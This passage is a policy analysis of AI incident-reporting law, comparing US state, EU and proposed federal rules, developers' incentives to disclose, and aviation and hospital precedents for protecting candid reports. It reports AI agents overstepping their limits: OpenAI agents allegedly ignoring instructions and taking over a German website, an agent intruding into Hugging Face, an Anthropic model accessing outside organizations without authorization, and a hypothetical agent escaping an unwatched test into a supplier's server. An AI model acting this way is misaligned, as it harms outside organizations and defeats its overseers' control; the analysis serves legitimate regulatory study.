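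The House referred the *FRONTIER Act* to committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026), and the bill does not appear to have become law by early December. A rival bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours.

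| | California | New York | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, for companies that sign it | No |
| Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes |
| What is the normal deadline? | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Commerce Department |
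| Can the public request it? | No | No | Article 78 protects confidential material | The reporting section has no express exemption |
| Does it limit use against the developer? | No | No | No, apart from the statement about wrongdoing | Not in the reporting section |

Without a death or injury, the intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent probably did not meet California's first or third trigger, and it was far too small to be a catastrophe. The deception trigger would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The EU code more clearly covers a serious cyberattack by a model.

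### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a large developer in California expects that reporting an incident will cost it $5 million in legal fees, settlements and lost business. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the facts will come out if it stays silent, which would cost it the same $5 million plus the maximum $1 million penalty. The expected cost of silence is 10% of $6 million, or $600,000. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 83%.

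The FRONTIER Act would change this calculation because its penalty could grow by $1 million a day. After 100 days without a report, the expected cost would be 10% of $105 million, or $10.5 million, so the company would save money by reporting. California's law also makes exposure more likely by protecting safety employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation or a serious danger.

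Governments can get more reports by penalizing developers that fail to report, as well as by protecting those that report candidly. Penalties do not help with near misses and other events that no law requires a developer to report. They also do little to improve the quality of reports, since a developer can meet California's requirements in a few careful sentences that omit the most useful lessons.

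### The inquiries of 2026

Developers can point to recent evidence that telling governments about an incident leads to more questions. In September, the European Commission was investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026). But an account of the incident had been published the previous Friday, so the Commission might have investigated even without OpenAI's report.

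The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

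The Commission may open formal investigations this month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that its research exemption excludes the tests.

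The US FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

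A company's lawyer could reasonably conclude from these inquiries that a voluntary disclosure may lead to compulsory ones. However, neither regulator has penalized the companies for disclosing, and the outside organizations affected by the intrusions could have revealed them. CISA 2015's ban on regulatory use of shared information would have offered little protection, because the FTC can demand a company's own records and read its public statements.

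### The case against protecting developers

The strongest reason to refuse immunity is that others may have to bear the harm from a developer's mistake. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may lose money and patients may lose their privacy, while most of the evidence stays with the developer. A law that canceled the hospital's claim in return for a report would leave the hospital worse off. It would also let developers spend less on containing their agents, because they could avoid liability by filing a report when one escaped.

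Another objection is that governments can require developers to share information, so they do not need to offer legal protection in exchange. California and New York both chose to require reports without offering immunity. The 2026 inquiries partly support this view, since the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

These are good arguments against excusing the incident but weaker ones against protecting the report. Suppose the law kept a developer's report out of court but left its server logs, emails and staff available to the hospital's lawyers. The hospital would have the same evidence as if the developer had never written the report, and without the protection the developer might not have written it. But a developer could put its only honest analysis of the incident into the protected report, so any protection needs to exclude records the developer would have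 kept anyway.

### An email to the US AI center

Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software and enters a supplier's server. The developer wants to email the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that works with developers to test their advanced models. The draft email describes the flaw and the agent's commands, explains why nobody was watching the test, and says that the model behind the agent can also help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

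CISA 2015 covers the flaw and the commands, but the email does not meet the U.S. Code's channel rule because it bypasses Homeland Security. The exception for a company's regulator does not apply, because the center does not regulate AI developers. Homeland Security automatically sends indicators to the Commerce Department, but emailing the center still does not count as using the required channel.

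The developer would therefore lose the act's bar on lawsuits over the email, but would keep the act's other protections for the flaw and the commands, including the disclosure exemption and the limits on regulators. The lost protection may matter little here, unless the developer also attached logs containing customers' data.

The developer can fix most of this by writing to the cybersecurity agency first and then discussing the indicators with the center. Copying both agencies on one email is less safe because it is unclear whether the indicators would count as "previously shared".

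The president could also designate the Commerce Department to run a second channel. The president would have to certify to Congress, at least 30 days beforehand, that the designation was necessary and fit the department's mission. The FRONTIER Act might have a similar effect by accident. If the new under secretary became the developers' regulator, an email to that office about a cybersecurity threat could fall within the exception for regulators.

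None of these routes would protect the explanation of the unwatched test or the finding about the virus, because neither is an indicator. FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information might cover them. If the developer had a cooperative research agreement with the center, a separate federal statute would prohibit the center from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information the developer supplied under that agreement. The statute does not stop regulators from using the information or private parties from suing.

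### A report to London or Brussels

Suppose the developer sends the same email to the UK's AI Security Institute. CISA 2015 permits sharing with the federal government and with "non-Federal entities", but the U.S. Code defines that term to exclude foreign powers. The institute is part of the British government, so it counts as a foreign power. The act therefore doesn't override other laws that might forbid the email, and it doesn't bar lawsuits over it.

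It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the European Commission. The definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and entities that they direct and control, but EU treaties require commissioners to act independently of national governments, so a developer could argue that the Commission falls outside it. No court appears to have decided this, so a cautious company would assume that the exclusion applies. The exclusion can also cover some organizations that look like ordinary companies, such as a utility that a foreign government controls.

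The exclusion affects only the message to the foreign government, so the act still protects a separate report of the flaw to the cybersecurity agency. But the act's use restrictions do not bind the foreign government, which could investigate the developer or pass the report to an American regulator. The regulator could then argue that it received the facts through a lawful disclosure outside the act.

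European reporting rules may also conflict with American privacy law. The EU code calls for the inputs that led to an incident, which may include users' conversations. If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception would not let a developer send those conversations to the Commission, because the exception covers only disclosures to American government agencies. The code allows redactions to comply with other EU laws but does not mention American laws. A developer could share the conversations with the user's consent, but an attacker is unlikely to give it.

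Export controls are another risk, because emailing technical information abroad can count as an export. US rules on technology for hacking tools have exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so a developer could probably describe a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. Those exceptions might not cover a model's weights or instructions for making a weapon.

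A developer's own findings are not normally classified, because classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some information about nuclear weapons design is restricted from the moment anyone creates it. A developer whose model produced such information could break the law by emailing the transcript to the British government, or even to the wrong US government office. The developer should first ask the US Department of Energy how to report the information. CISA 2015 does not override the government's rules for classified information.

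### How aviation rewards candor

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year but decided that pilots would be more candid with an organization that could not punish them. So NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts may call for more details, then remove the names and return a dated slip that proves the person filed a report.

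FAA regulations prohibit the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the program excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the penalty on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
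- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record the violation. The program also doesn't give anyone immunity from lawsuits, though a report without names is of limited use to a plaintiff.

NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust the program. It is harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

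AI developers could not easily copy the anonymity of NASA's program. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a description of one model's unusual behavior may identify its maker, whereas thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. NASA's program also mainly protects individuals. A separate FAA program is a closer precedent for companies. It lets an airline avoid a fine if it promptly discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and agrees on a lasting fix.

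### What hospitals get for reporting mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports from private lawsuits as well as regulators. Hospitals and other health providers can send analyses of mistakes to patient safety organizations, which study them and recommend improvements. The act makes this material privileged, so plaintiffs generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The material is also exempt from FOIA, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it can be fined.

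The act does not protect a patient's medical record, billing records or other original documents. It also does not protect information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its reporting system. A court can order disclosure of protected material for a criminal case if it finds, after a private review, that the material contains evidence of a crime, is important to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

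These exclusions have caused long disputes. Hospitals have tried to claim the privilege for incident reports that state law required them to keep, and courts in Kentucky and Florida have rejected broad versions of that claim. In 2016 the federal health department advised that records created to meet another legal duty do not qualify. AI developers would face the same problem if they wanted to protect a voluntary analysis of an incident that California required them to report.

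Some evidence suggests that hospitals value the scheme. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm, though this was the hospitals' own opinion. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) found harmful events in nearly a quarter of sampled 2018 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Thirteen years of legal protection had clearly not solved the problem, but there might have been more harm without the act.

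### Which protections would fit which risks?

The aviation and hospital schemes protect reports but leave most of the underlying facts available to investigators. Several protections for AI developers could follow the same approach, and Congress could adopt each one separately.

| Protection | Risk it would remove | Abuse it could invite | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclosure exemption for the whole AI incident report | A rival or attacker obtains the report through a records request | A company hides a danger from the public | The government publishes anonymized lessons by a fixed date |
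| Preservation of privilege and trade secrets | A company loses legal rights by reporting | A company labels ordinary facts as privileged | The rule preserves existing rights but creates none |
| A ban on using the report in enforcement | A regulator treats the report as a confession | A company reports early to obstruct an investigation | The regulator may use evidence from other sources |
| A ban on using the report in private lawsuits | A plaintiff quotes the report in court | A company puts its only honest analysis in the report | Logs, emails and ordinary business records stay available |
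| Liability protection for sending the report | A user or business partner sues over the disclosure | A company sends the government private conversations it does not need | The company must remove unrelated personal information |
| A reduced penalty for prompt reporting | An honest mistake leads to a large fine | A company treats reporting as a substitute for care | The reduction excludes deliberate, reckless and repeated violations |
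| Permission to report to selected foreign governments | US law blocks an urgent warning abroad | A foreign government uses the report for surveillance or commercial gain | The other government first accepts similar limits on use |

The two bans on use would be the hardest to write. A narrow ban would keep only the report itself out of a case, while a broader one would also exclude evidence that investigators found by using the report. Developers would prefer the broader one, because a regulator could learn from a report exactly which emails to request.

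The prosecution of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, shows the danger of broad protection. Congress gave North immunity for his televised testimony. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions, partly because the testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. Under a similarly broad rule for AI incidents, a developer that expected an investigation could quickly report everything, then argue that its report had tainted the government's evidence. The narrow ban would avoid most of that problem but give developers less protection.

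A reduced penalty would reward candor at less cost to victims, because it would affect only what the company owes the government. In the earlier example, suppose a fine accounted for $3 million of the $5 million cost of reporting. Waiving it would cut that cost to $2 million, but silence would still have an expected cost of only $600,000. The company would still save money by staying silent unless the chance of exposure rose above one in three, so lawmakers might need to combine the waiver with a larger penalty for concealment.

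Developers might also be more candid if the recipient could not punish them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could play a role like NASA's, removing names and passing on technical lessons while another agency enforced the law. But the FRONTIER Act would make the center's department an enforcer, so Congress would have to separate receiving reports from enforcement within the department or choose another recipient. Any arrangement would also need an emergency exception, since an official who learned that an AI agent was still attacking a hospital would have to warn the hospital and the police at once.
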